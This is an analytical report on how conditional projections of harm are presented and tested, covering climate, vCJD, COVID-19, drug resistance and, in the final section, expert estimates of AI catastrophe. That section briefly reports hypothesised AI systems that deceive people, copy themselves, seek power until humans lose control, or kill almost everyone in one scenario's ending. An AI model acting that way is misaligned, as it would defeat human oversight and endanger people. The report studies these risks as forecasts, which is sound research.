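*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a study in which some people read only that the sea would rise by about 4 feet. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third also read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both cases than among those who read only the single estimate.

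Half of the participants then read that storm surges could worsen the effects of sea-level rise "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of the range. The share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. According to Stanford News, the findings held regardless of education and political party.

Neither number is very precise. The study had six groups, with about 196 people in each if the groups were equal, and a simple comparison of two groups of that size can be off by up to about 10 points. The researchers may have used a more sensitive analysis. Still, it is safer to say, as Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers, did, that the gains "may be nullified" than to claim that the storm warning left scientists worse off than if they had given no range.

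It's also unclear what people disliked about the warning. It stated that scientists can't calculate the damage, but it also introduced a new danger and mentioned only that things could get worse. Some readers may have reacted to the extra bad news rather than to the missing limits on the damage. Testing a statement that the damage could be unpredictably larger or smaller would have helped separate these explanations.

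*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post by one of the researchers, adds that people who saw both the best and the worst case considered sea-level rise a more serious problem. As in the experiments on unemployment and migration, people accepted uncertainty with numerical limits but reacted badly to an open-ended statement that a number might be wrong.

Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has clear limits and avoid overwhelming the public with uncertainty they can't quantify. This may protect scientists' credibility, but it would be bad advice for many projections of harm. Most estimates of economic damage leave out tipping points, for example, and readers who aren't told this will think the range covers more than it does. A writer could say "This range does not include damage from storm surges" without calling the future unpredictable.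 It is unclear whether readers would respond better to that than to the warning in the experiment.

### Do readers keep the "if"?

None of these experiments, which date from 2009 to 2020, tested whether readers remember the condition attached to a projection. Their results on ranges don't show this either. Someone told that high emissions would cause between 60,000 and 160,000 additional deaths a year could understand the range but forget that it depends on high emissions, and so expect those deaths to happen.

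The Illinois experiment came closest, because one of its sentences, taken from an IPCC report, was conditional. According to that sentence, continued emissions "at or above current rates" would cause changes in the climate that would "very likely" be larger than those of the 20th century. The IPCC meant a probability above 90% if emissions continued at those rates. But Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers only what probability the authors had in mind, so a volunteer could have answered 95% whether they remembered the condition or overlooked it.

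It is hard to guess what a proper test would find. Naming the scenario might remind readers that the harm isn't certain. It could also make the harm seem more likely by explaining how it would come about. Tversky and Kahneman found that forecasters rated an event as more likely when its description included a cause.

Researchers could run such a test with the invented country described earlier. A news story would give readers the chance of each scenario and the chance of more than 60,000 additional heat deaths a year under each. Readers would then estimate the overall chance of that many deaths. The right answer is about 10%, while 95% is the chance under high emissions alone. Many people would get the arithmetic wrong, but those who answer 95% have probably ignored the condition. Different groups could see "under high emissions" in the headline, in the same sentence as the number or in the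 last paragraph, and others could see only a code such as SSP5-8.5. The researchers could ask everyone again a week later.

Anyone testing whether readers understand a projection of deaths under high emissions should also ask what they would conclude if emissions turned out low and far fewer people died. A reader who answers that the scientists got it wrong hasn't understood the condition, even if they can repeat it word for word.

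## How can a projection be checked when its scenario did not happen?

If emissions turn out lower than a projection assumed and fewer people die, the death toll alone can't show whether the projection was sound. Researchers can still test it by repeating the calculation with actual emissions, or by checking a single step, such as the risk of death at a given temperature. Climate scientists have tested projections of global warming this way. Projections of deaths are harder to test, as three well-known examples for infectious diseases show.

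### Separating emissions from physics

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each projection with the warming observed from the year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came earlier. It left an eighteenth projection, from 2007, out of the main comparison because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

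The first test compared the projected and observed rates of warming over time. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. A projection can fail this test because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its creators guessed future emissions wrongly.

To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences in watts per square metre:

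implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so dividing the temperature rise by the rise in forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's forcing rises by 1.2 watts per square metre and its temperature by 0.6°C, while the real forcing rises by 0.8 and the real temperature by 0.4°C. The model has 50% too much warming, but the implied warming from doubling is 1.85°C in both cases, so the whole error comes from the forcing.

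| | Consistent with observations | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

Fourteen projections passed the test that accounts for forcing, compared with 10 on the other test, but the projections' average skill was 0.69 on both. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. Part of the increase in passes probably reflects a wider margin of error, because nobody knows exactly how much forcing there was.

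The most famous of these projections comes from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues, who ran one model with three scenarios. Under Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, the model projected about 54% more warming than occurred. The scenario's forcing also rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Hausfather and colleagues found that the projection was consistent with observations once they allowed for the difference in forcing, though critics have often cited the excess warming as a failure of climate models.

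If warming is proportional to forcing, though, the extra forcing explains only about half of the excess. The model still warmed about 21% more per unit of forcing than the real climate did (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). It passed the test because the observations are uncertain enough to allow a gap of that size. "Consistent" therefore means only that the test found no clear error.

Hansen's Scenario C came from the same model but failed both tests. Its forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, while temperatures keep rising because the oceans are slow to warm. Dividing the warming by the change in forcing therefore exaggerates the model's response. When a scenario differs this much from reality, researchers have to run the model again with the actual forcing.

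J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection got the warming right because two errors cancelled out. Like several other models of that decade, his left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made its response to forcing too strong. It also included no human influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak. The projection therefore passed the test for warming over time but failed the one for forcing.

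RealClimate's conclusion that models were getting warming right "for mostly the right reasons" is fair as long as readers notice the word "mostly". The IPCC's sixth assessment includes a figure, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, that also plots past projections against both time and forcing.

These tests cover only global temperature. Researchers could test a projection of heat deaths in a similar way, but they couldn't just divide deaths by degrees, because the risk of death rises faster at higher temperatures. They would have to put the actual temperatures, population and death rates into the original calculation, then compare the result with the number of people who died on hot days.

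### Variant CJD: a range too wide to fail

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Doctors in Britain first recognised it in 1996, when most of the exposure had already happened. The death toll therefore depended less on future policy than on how many people were infected and how long the disease takes to appear, both of which were unknown.

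Brown, Will and colleagues wrote in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (2001) that nobody could yet predict the size of the variant CJD outbreak, which had averaged only 10 to 15 cases a year. In a 2002 paper in *Nature*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his colleagues estimated that infected beef would cause between 50 and 50,000 future deaths in Britain. The upper limit rose to 150,000 in a worst case in which BSE had also spread to sheep.

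*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports 178 UK cases in total, including those before 2002. The epidemic peaked in 2000, and the last known patient died in 2016. That total is near the bottom of the 2002 range. The range wasn't wrong, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because its upper limit was a thousand times its lower one.

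A later, more precise forecast has done worse. In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) expected cases to peak at about 11 a year, with a 95% range of 1 to 65. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast, apparently the same one, of 390 future cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Only six or seven people developed the disease between 2011 and 2023.

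The 2010 forecast covers several decades, so it could still come true. But Roberts and colleagues now expect an average of only 2.7 more cases and put the chance of no more cases at 48%. Even their deliberately pessimistic scenario has at most 65, which is below the 2010 range.

The high end of that range assumed that many people carried the infection without symptoms and would pass it on, for instance through donated blood. Researchers found abnormal protein in about one in every 2,000 to 4,000 stored appendixes, though it's unclear what this means, because some of the samples dated from before BSE. But only three people are known to have fallen ill with vCJD from a transfusion, and none of them were infected after 1999, when Britain began removing white cells from donated blood. Saying that safer blood removed the condition the forecast depended on would be a poor defense, because the blood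 was already safer in 2010.

Roberts and colleagues also tested their own model on data they had held back, which researchers can do without waiting decades. When they fitted it to cases up to 2006, it predicted 6.8 cases for 2007 to 2023, but there were 18. When they fitted it to cases up to 2010, it predicted 1.6 for the following years, but there were 6. These underestimates are a reason for caution about the new forecast, though most of the cases it predicts would be among people with different genes from those in the test.

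### COVID-19: a warning that removed its own condition

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, projected that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They simulated people meeting at home, school, work and elsewhere, and assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. About 81% of the population would catch the virus, and 0.9% of those infected would die.

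The condition was that governments would take no measures and people would not change their behaviour, which the researchers called "unlikely" when they gave the result. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) also gave a condition, but a broader one, reporting that these deaths could occur "if extreme action isn't taken". The researchers estimated that milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, could roughly halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain.

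Axios also reported that the projection prompted both governments to change policy. Strict measures followed within days, so the projection for an unmitigated epidemic no longer applied. By March 2022, the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. This is far below the projected 510,000, but it doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

The gap between projected and actual deaths doesn't show that the projection was right either. Many people would have stayed at home without being told to, and Ferguson and colleagues considered such changes in behaviour highly likely. It is therefore wrong to credit governments, as some people do, with saving everyone in the gap. The gap also reflects vaccines and any errors in the model.

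The report also projected that if Britain suppressed the virus with strict measures, between 5,600 and 120,000 people would die over two years, depending on the measures and on how easily the virus spread. These scenarios didn't happen either. They assumed that the government would reintroduce measures whenever cases passed a fixed level, and they included neither vaccines nor the more contagious variants that appeared later. The actual toll was higher than the whole range, but this doesn't by itself show that the projections were wrong.

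A better test is to check each step of the projection separately. For example, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a range of 0.4 to 1.4%. Researchers can compare that with the share of infected people who died in the first wave, using antibody tests to estimate how many had been infected. This comparison works even though the scenario did not happen, because lockdowns change the number of infections much more than the risk of death after infection. That risk plays the same role here as warming per unit of forcing does in climate projections.

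### Drug-resistant infections: a date still in the future

In 2014, a review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, estimated that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing of Antimicrobial Peptides to Better Predict Efficacy* gives the toll at the time as 700,000 a year. The 2050 estimate covers three kinds of bacteria, as well as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

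People have widely quoted the figure of 10 million deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance, often without a range or the assumptions behind it. *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, 2016) attributes the number to a model by the consultancy KPMG. KPMG considered four scenarios, in which resistance either rose by 40 percentage points or reached 100%, and infection rates either stayed the same or doubled. The 10 million figure seems to be based on a sharp early rise of 40 points and a doubling of infections. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support any of the four scenarios.

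They also criticised KPMG's starting estimate of current harm, which relied on bloodstream infections recorded mainly in large European hospitals. To estimate other infections, KPMG used ratios from two older studies, one with 12 relevant bloodstream infections and the other with four. It also assumed that each infection would remain as deadly as before, although treatment for severe infections was improving. The review gave no confidence intervals, and no journal had peer-reviewed the estimate. O'Neill's team had acknowledged that their numbers were "broad brush estimates", but people who quote the headline figure can easily leave out such a warning.

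Ten years later, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gave a forecast for the same year as part of the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the toll of diseases worldwide. The forecast has two numbers because the result depends on which world is used for comparison.

| Deaths a year from resistant bacteria | 2021 | 2050 (95% range) |
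|---|---|---|
| *Attributable*: compared with the same infections without resistance | 1.14 million | 1.91 million (1.56–2.26) |
| *Associated*: compared with no infection at all | 4.71 million | 8.22 million (6.85–9.65) |

Naghavi and colleagues describe the 10 million as "somewhat larger" than their figure for associated deaths, but say a direct comparison isn't possible because their forecast covers many more bacteria and drugs and leaves out malaria and HIV. Using associated deaths also makes O'Neill's projection look closer to theirs. His team used estimates of the extra deaths that resistance causes, at least for bacteria, which are closer to attributable deaths. The 10 million is more than five times the new forecast for attributable deaths.

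We can already check whether the scenario is coming true, even though the true number for 2050 is still unknown and one forecast can't prove another wrong. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance fell slightly between 2019 and 2021, from 1.20 to 1.14 million, though the pandemic may explain this. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports WHO data showing that resistance rose in more than 40% of the tracked combinations of bacteria and drugs between 2018 and 2023. Resistance is clearly a growing problem, but a rise in fewer than half of the combinations doesn't look like a sharp jump everywhere. The data are also incomplete, because 48% of countries sent WHO none for 2023.

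The newer forecast will be easier to check. Naghavi and colleagues describe their main scenario as the most likely future, so they can't excuse a miss by saying they never expected that scenario. They also forecast 1.28 million attributable deaths in 2030, with a range of 1.10 to 1.48 million. Researchers will still have to estimate the actual deaths with a model, and the estimates change with the method. An earlier study estimated 1.27 million attributable deaths in 2019, while the new one estimates 1.20 million. That difference is nearly half the increase Naghavi and colleagues expect between 2022 and 2030, so a fair check would have to use the same method for both years.

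### How "the scenario did not happen" becomes an excuse

Few scenarios come true in every detail, so a researcher can nearly always find a reason why a wrong projection doesn't count. In the test of climate models, the forcing was clearly too strong or too weak in eight of the 17 projections. If the modellers had withdrawn those eight, nobody would have learned that six passed and two failed when the test accounted for the error in forcing.

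A wrong projection is easiest to excuse when its condition is vague. People often quote the projection of 10 million deaths in 2050 with a condition such as "unless the world acts". In 2016, countries at the United Nations reaffirmed their commitment to develop national plans against drug resistance, but Naghavi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 11.3% of countries were funding their plans. A defender of the estimate could point to the plans and claim that the world acted if 3 million people die, or point to the lack of funding and claim that it didn't if 10 million die.

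O'Neill's team could have prevented this with two sentences in 2014. A lapse condition might have read: "This projection no longer applies if resistance in these bacteria has risen by less than 20 percentage points by 2030." A failure condition might have read: "The projection is wrong if resistance and infections rise as assumed, but fewer than 5 million or more than 15 million people a year die in 2050." (The thresholds are only examples.)

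Each condition should name a measurement, a threshold, a date and a source of data. Otherwise, people can argue afterwards about whether the condition was met.

The threshold for failure should depend on the projection's range. If a range is meant to include the outcome nine times in ten, even a perfect method will miss once in ten. A single narrow miss is therefore weak evidence of an error, while several misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

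Researchers can also specify what findings would show that an individual step in a projection is wrong. These tests remain useful even if the scenario does not happen. For example, KPMG assumed that each infection would stay as deadly as before. If better care halves the risk of death from a resistant infection, that assumption is wrong whatever happens to resistance. For heat deaths, researchers could set such a test for the relative risk of death on days above 30°C, which they can measure every summer.

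### Signposts

A planner usually needs to know that an assumption is weakening before it fails. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called *assumption-based planning* for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and identify the ones that could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose *signposts*, which are events or measurements that would show that the assumption is weakening. They also decide what they can do to keep the assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

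Coal use would have been an obvious signpost for RCP8.5, which depends heavily on coal. If its creators had published the coal use they expected in 2015 and 2020, other researchers would have had a clear reason to stop treating the scenario as the expected future.

Ferguson and colleagues built something similar into their simulations of COVID-19. Social distancing and school closures began when the number of new intensive-care patients in a week passed one threshold and ended when it fell below another. With all four of the measures they considered and the standard assumption about how the virus spreads, they projected 8,700 deaths over two years if the threshold for starting was 60 patients a week, and 39,000 if it was 400.

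Intensive-care cases are a late signal because people fall seriously ill some time after infection. Ferguson and colleagues expected new measures to take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases. A late signal is a much bigger problem for a council whose sea wall would take ten years to build, so the council needs an earlier signpost than floods, such as the rate of sea-level rise.

### Forecasts that count only if the condition holds

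Forecasting competitions can test conditional claims with questions such as "If global emissions in 2035 are higher than in 2025, will more than 60,000 people die of heat in Europe that summer?" If emissions are not higher, the organisers void the question and score nobody. Participants can't blame a wrong forecast on the scenario, because the question states in advance when a forecast counts.

One common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*:

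Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. In the invented country, the chance of more than 60,000 additional heat deaths a year was 95% under high emissions and 1% under low emissions. If emissions turn out low, the organisers void the 95% forecast. The 1% forecast scores 0.0001 if deaths stay below 60,000, and 0.98 if they don't. Asking about both scenarios means that one forecast can be scored whichever of the two happens.

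A forecaster can also give probabilities for the scenarios themselves. A different measure, the *logarithmic score*, then separates a bad guess about emissions from a bad projection of harm:

−ln P(scenario and harm) = −ln P(scenario) − ln P(harm given scenario)

Suppose the forecaster gave high emissions a 10% chance, but they happen, and more than 60,000 people a year die. The penalty, where lower is again better, is 2.30 for the scenario and 0.05 for the harm. The forecaster was badly wrong about emissions but right about the harm they would cause. Hausfather and colleagues separated these two kinds of error in much the same way for climate models.

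Conditional questions work poorly for unlikely scenarios. If a question has a 95% chance of being void, participants have little reason to think about it carefully, and the organisers will rarely learn who was right. Organisers can partly solve this by asking many questions about the near future. A question about next summer's deaths at a given temperature tests the exposure-response function and is less likely to be void than a question about a high-emissions world in 2050.

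Conditional forecasts also don't isolate the effect of the condition. Countries might emit more because their economies are growing fast, and that growth could also pay for air conditioning and hospitals. A good forecaster would allow for this, but a projection that changes only the climate leaves it out. Researchers who test a projection against conditional forecasts therefore have to make sure that both use the same assumptions about income and population.

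### What the death toll in 2050 could show

Suppose researchers agreed beforehand to count 5 to 15 million deaths as a match for O'Neill's estimate, and then obtained reliable data on drug-resistant infections in 2050. They could draw the following conclusions.

| Did resistance rise by 40 points and infections double? | Did about 10 million people die that year? | What researchers could conclude |
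|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The result supports the projection. They should still check that each infection was about as deadly as assumed, because two errors may have cancelled out. |
| Yes | No | The projection failed, because its scenario held but the death toll didn't match. The error could be in the number of infections at the start or in how deadly they were. |
| No | Yes | The match doesn't support the projection. If resistance and infections rose less than assumed, the model should have given fewer deaths, so it probably underestimated the harm or left out some of its causes. |
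| No | No | The death toll alone neither supports nor refutes the projection. Researchers would have to repeat the calculation with the actual rates of resistance and infection. |

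## How are long-range estimates of AI harm presented now?

Most estimates of future harm from artificial intelligence (AI) come from asking people for their judgment. AI researchers have no chain of models like the one for heat deaths. Their most detailed estimates cover only the next five years. Estimates that extend decades ahead usually give the chance of human extinction or the date of a new technology, and rarely describe the world in which either would happen.

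### What 272 experts expected by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 risks would cause between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

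For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale in one of eight other areas, such as "global democratic collapse". A pandemic that killed two million people and a wave of fraud that cost $150 billion would both count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

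The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity.

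| Risk | Business as Usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the cause is misuse or an accident. Under Business as Usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five did, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

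These percentages can't be added up. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both of the first two risks, and one catastrophe could make others more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

### An interval for the average, not for the experts

The range "16.9 to 26.4%" is an interval for the mean of the experts' answers, though many readers would take it to mean that most of the experts gave answers in that range. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by drawing many new panels at random from the experts' answers and seeing how much the mean changed. It shows how different the mean might have been with other experts of the same kind.

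Suppose 50 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and another 50 put it at 40%. The mean is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 25%, but no expert gave an answer in that range. Surveying more experts would narrow the interval, even if they disagreed just as much and knew nothing new about AI.

We can roughly estimate how much the experts disagreed. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points if 34 experts rated that risk, and about 31 points if 163 did. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is.

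The two scenarios are also loosely defined. Business as Usual means "no new policy", but it is unclear which policies count as new. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If more companies do so, one expert could call it existing practice and another an additional mitigation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would influence the answers. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies as a result. The drop from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't estimate the effect of any particular policy.

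The paper's abstract ties the 18 risks to "a business-as-usual scenario", but its conclusion presents the same result as what experts estimated for the next five years, without mentioning the scenario. A journalist who read only the conclusion would report the result as an unconditional forecast.

The level of the estimates is less certain than the decimals suggest. Experts could nominate themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field, which they may worry about more than most people do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. They also report that forecasting tournaments gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments asked about much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes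 from the question and how much from the forecasters.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because 10 to 15 years would have added a lot of uncertainty without making the results much more useful. Their figures can't be extended to 2050. A 21.5% chance in every five-year period would compound to about 70% over 25 years, but this assumes that AI stays equally dangerous and that governments add no safeguards in that time.

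### Scenarios and triggers

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

- In *progress stalls*, AI remains roughly as capable as in 2025 and needs a lot of human help.
- In *progress slows*, it becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks.
- In *progress continues*, it can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
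- In *progress accelerates*, it matches or surpasses people at mental work and can pursue broad goals on its own.

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives them no probabilities. AI's gains since 2025 are already evidence against the first. The scenarios describe only what AI can do. Estimating the harm under one of them, such as the number of deaths or lost jobs if "progress continues", would also require estimating who would use the AI, for what, and with which safeguards.

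*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews forecasts of when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers don't endorse any date. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the forecast would differ with more investment or a new treaty, because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own decisions would change it.

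METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs such surveys. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical test results. According to Bengio and colleagues, the median expert saw a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and the median superforecaster 8%. The forecasters' estimate (presumably the superforecasters', since the experts' was already higher) rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Such a condition is much easier to check than "business as usual", but 18 people are too few to give a reliable number.

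Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set triggers for reconsidering their plans. For example, governments would need to revise assumptions based on AGI arriving late if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research. These triggers resemble lapse conditions, but they lack a date and a data source. The second trigger would be hard for outsiders to check because AI companies hold the best evidence.

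The same review warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that lead automatically to a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. That is a good argument against fixing the response years ahead, but a weaker one against fixing the measurement, since people would argue less about whether AI had crossed a threshold if they had agreed beforehand how to measure it.

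*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is a single detailed story instead of a set of scenarios. AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people, and in one of the two endings they kill almost everyone. In a 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the early part of the story with what had happened and judged that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. At that speed, a development that the story placed two years after publication would take about 27 to 34 months. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had already moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

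Publishing a comparison like this is good practice, though it would be more convincing if outsiders had done the grading. It tests how fast AI is improving, not whether more capable AI would turn on people. The new dates in the 2026 update also depend on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments ordered a long pause, the dates would no longer apply, but that wouldn't show they were wrong.

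### Estimates for 2050 and 2100

For horizons of decades, the most recent figures come from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

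A headline might reduce this to "Experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. To put it back, we can multiply:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, given AGI before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, not 50%. The same method gives about 20% by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s, and 60% by 2065.

Even these numbers are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 60% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 16%, 30% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

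The 80% also depends on the panel's judgment, because it is the chance that most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. The institute similarly described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, a mistake that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress". Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but thought that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute has corrected its wording. One commenter defended the question itself, arguing that people may answer more honestly when asked what others will think.

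AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers who publish on AI. In its 2023 survey, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, which Sarma and colleagues note was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two questions sound alike. Sarma and colleagues also report that different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but Sarma and colleagues leave out this condition when they summarise the 2047 result.

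These dates aren't estimates of harm, which AI Impacts asked about separately. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 10% among others who were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so the respondents may have made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

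Two older estimates are still widely known. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, participants estimated roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the risk into six steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level (65%).
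2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who assumes that such AI will be possible by 2070 can drop the 65% and get about 8%. Separating the steps lets readers see where they disagree with him. But the total can be too low if people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, or if a catastrophe could happen in some other way.

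Few estimates combine a distant date, a scenario and an amount of harm. A 2026 survey of economic forecasts comes closest. The experts surveyed expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is "rapid". They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Attributing the whole fall to AI would therefore roughly double the estimated harm.

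### The estimates side by side

| Source | Harm measured | Horizon | Scenario | Range and what it covers | Lapse or failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks | 2030 | Two, with one sentence each | 95% interval for the experts' mean | None |
| OECD, in Bengio and colleagues | None, only what AI can do | 2030 | Four | No range within a scenario | None |
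| Sarma and colleagues | None, only a review of dates for AGI | Late 2020s to beyond 2050 | Groups of assumptions about AI progress | Spread between forecasts | Triggers for reassessment, without dates |
| *AI 2027* | Human extinction, in one ending | About 2030 | One detailed story with two endings | None in the story | None in the story, but its writers later graded its speed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None, only the date of AGI | 2100 | None | Middle half of the likely dates, if AGI comes before 2100 | The panel's own agreement decides whether AGI exists |
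| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Extinction or a similar loss of power | No date in the main question | None for the harm | Median of individual answers | None |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Six conditional steps | Single estimate for each step | None |

Most sources that describe a scenario stop around 2030, and most longer-range sources don't describe one. Carlsmith's chain is an exception, but its six steps are parts of one forecast, not alternative futures.

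### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

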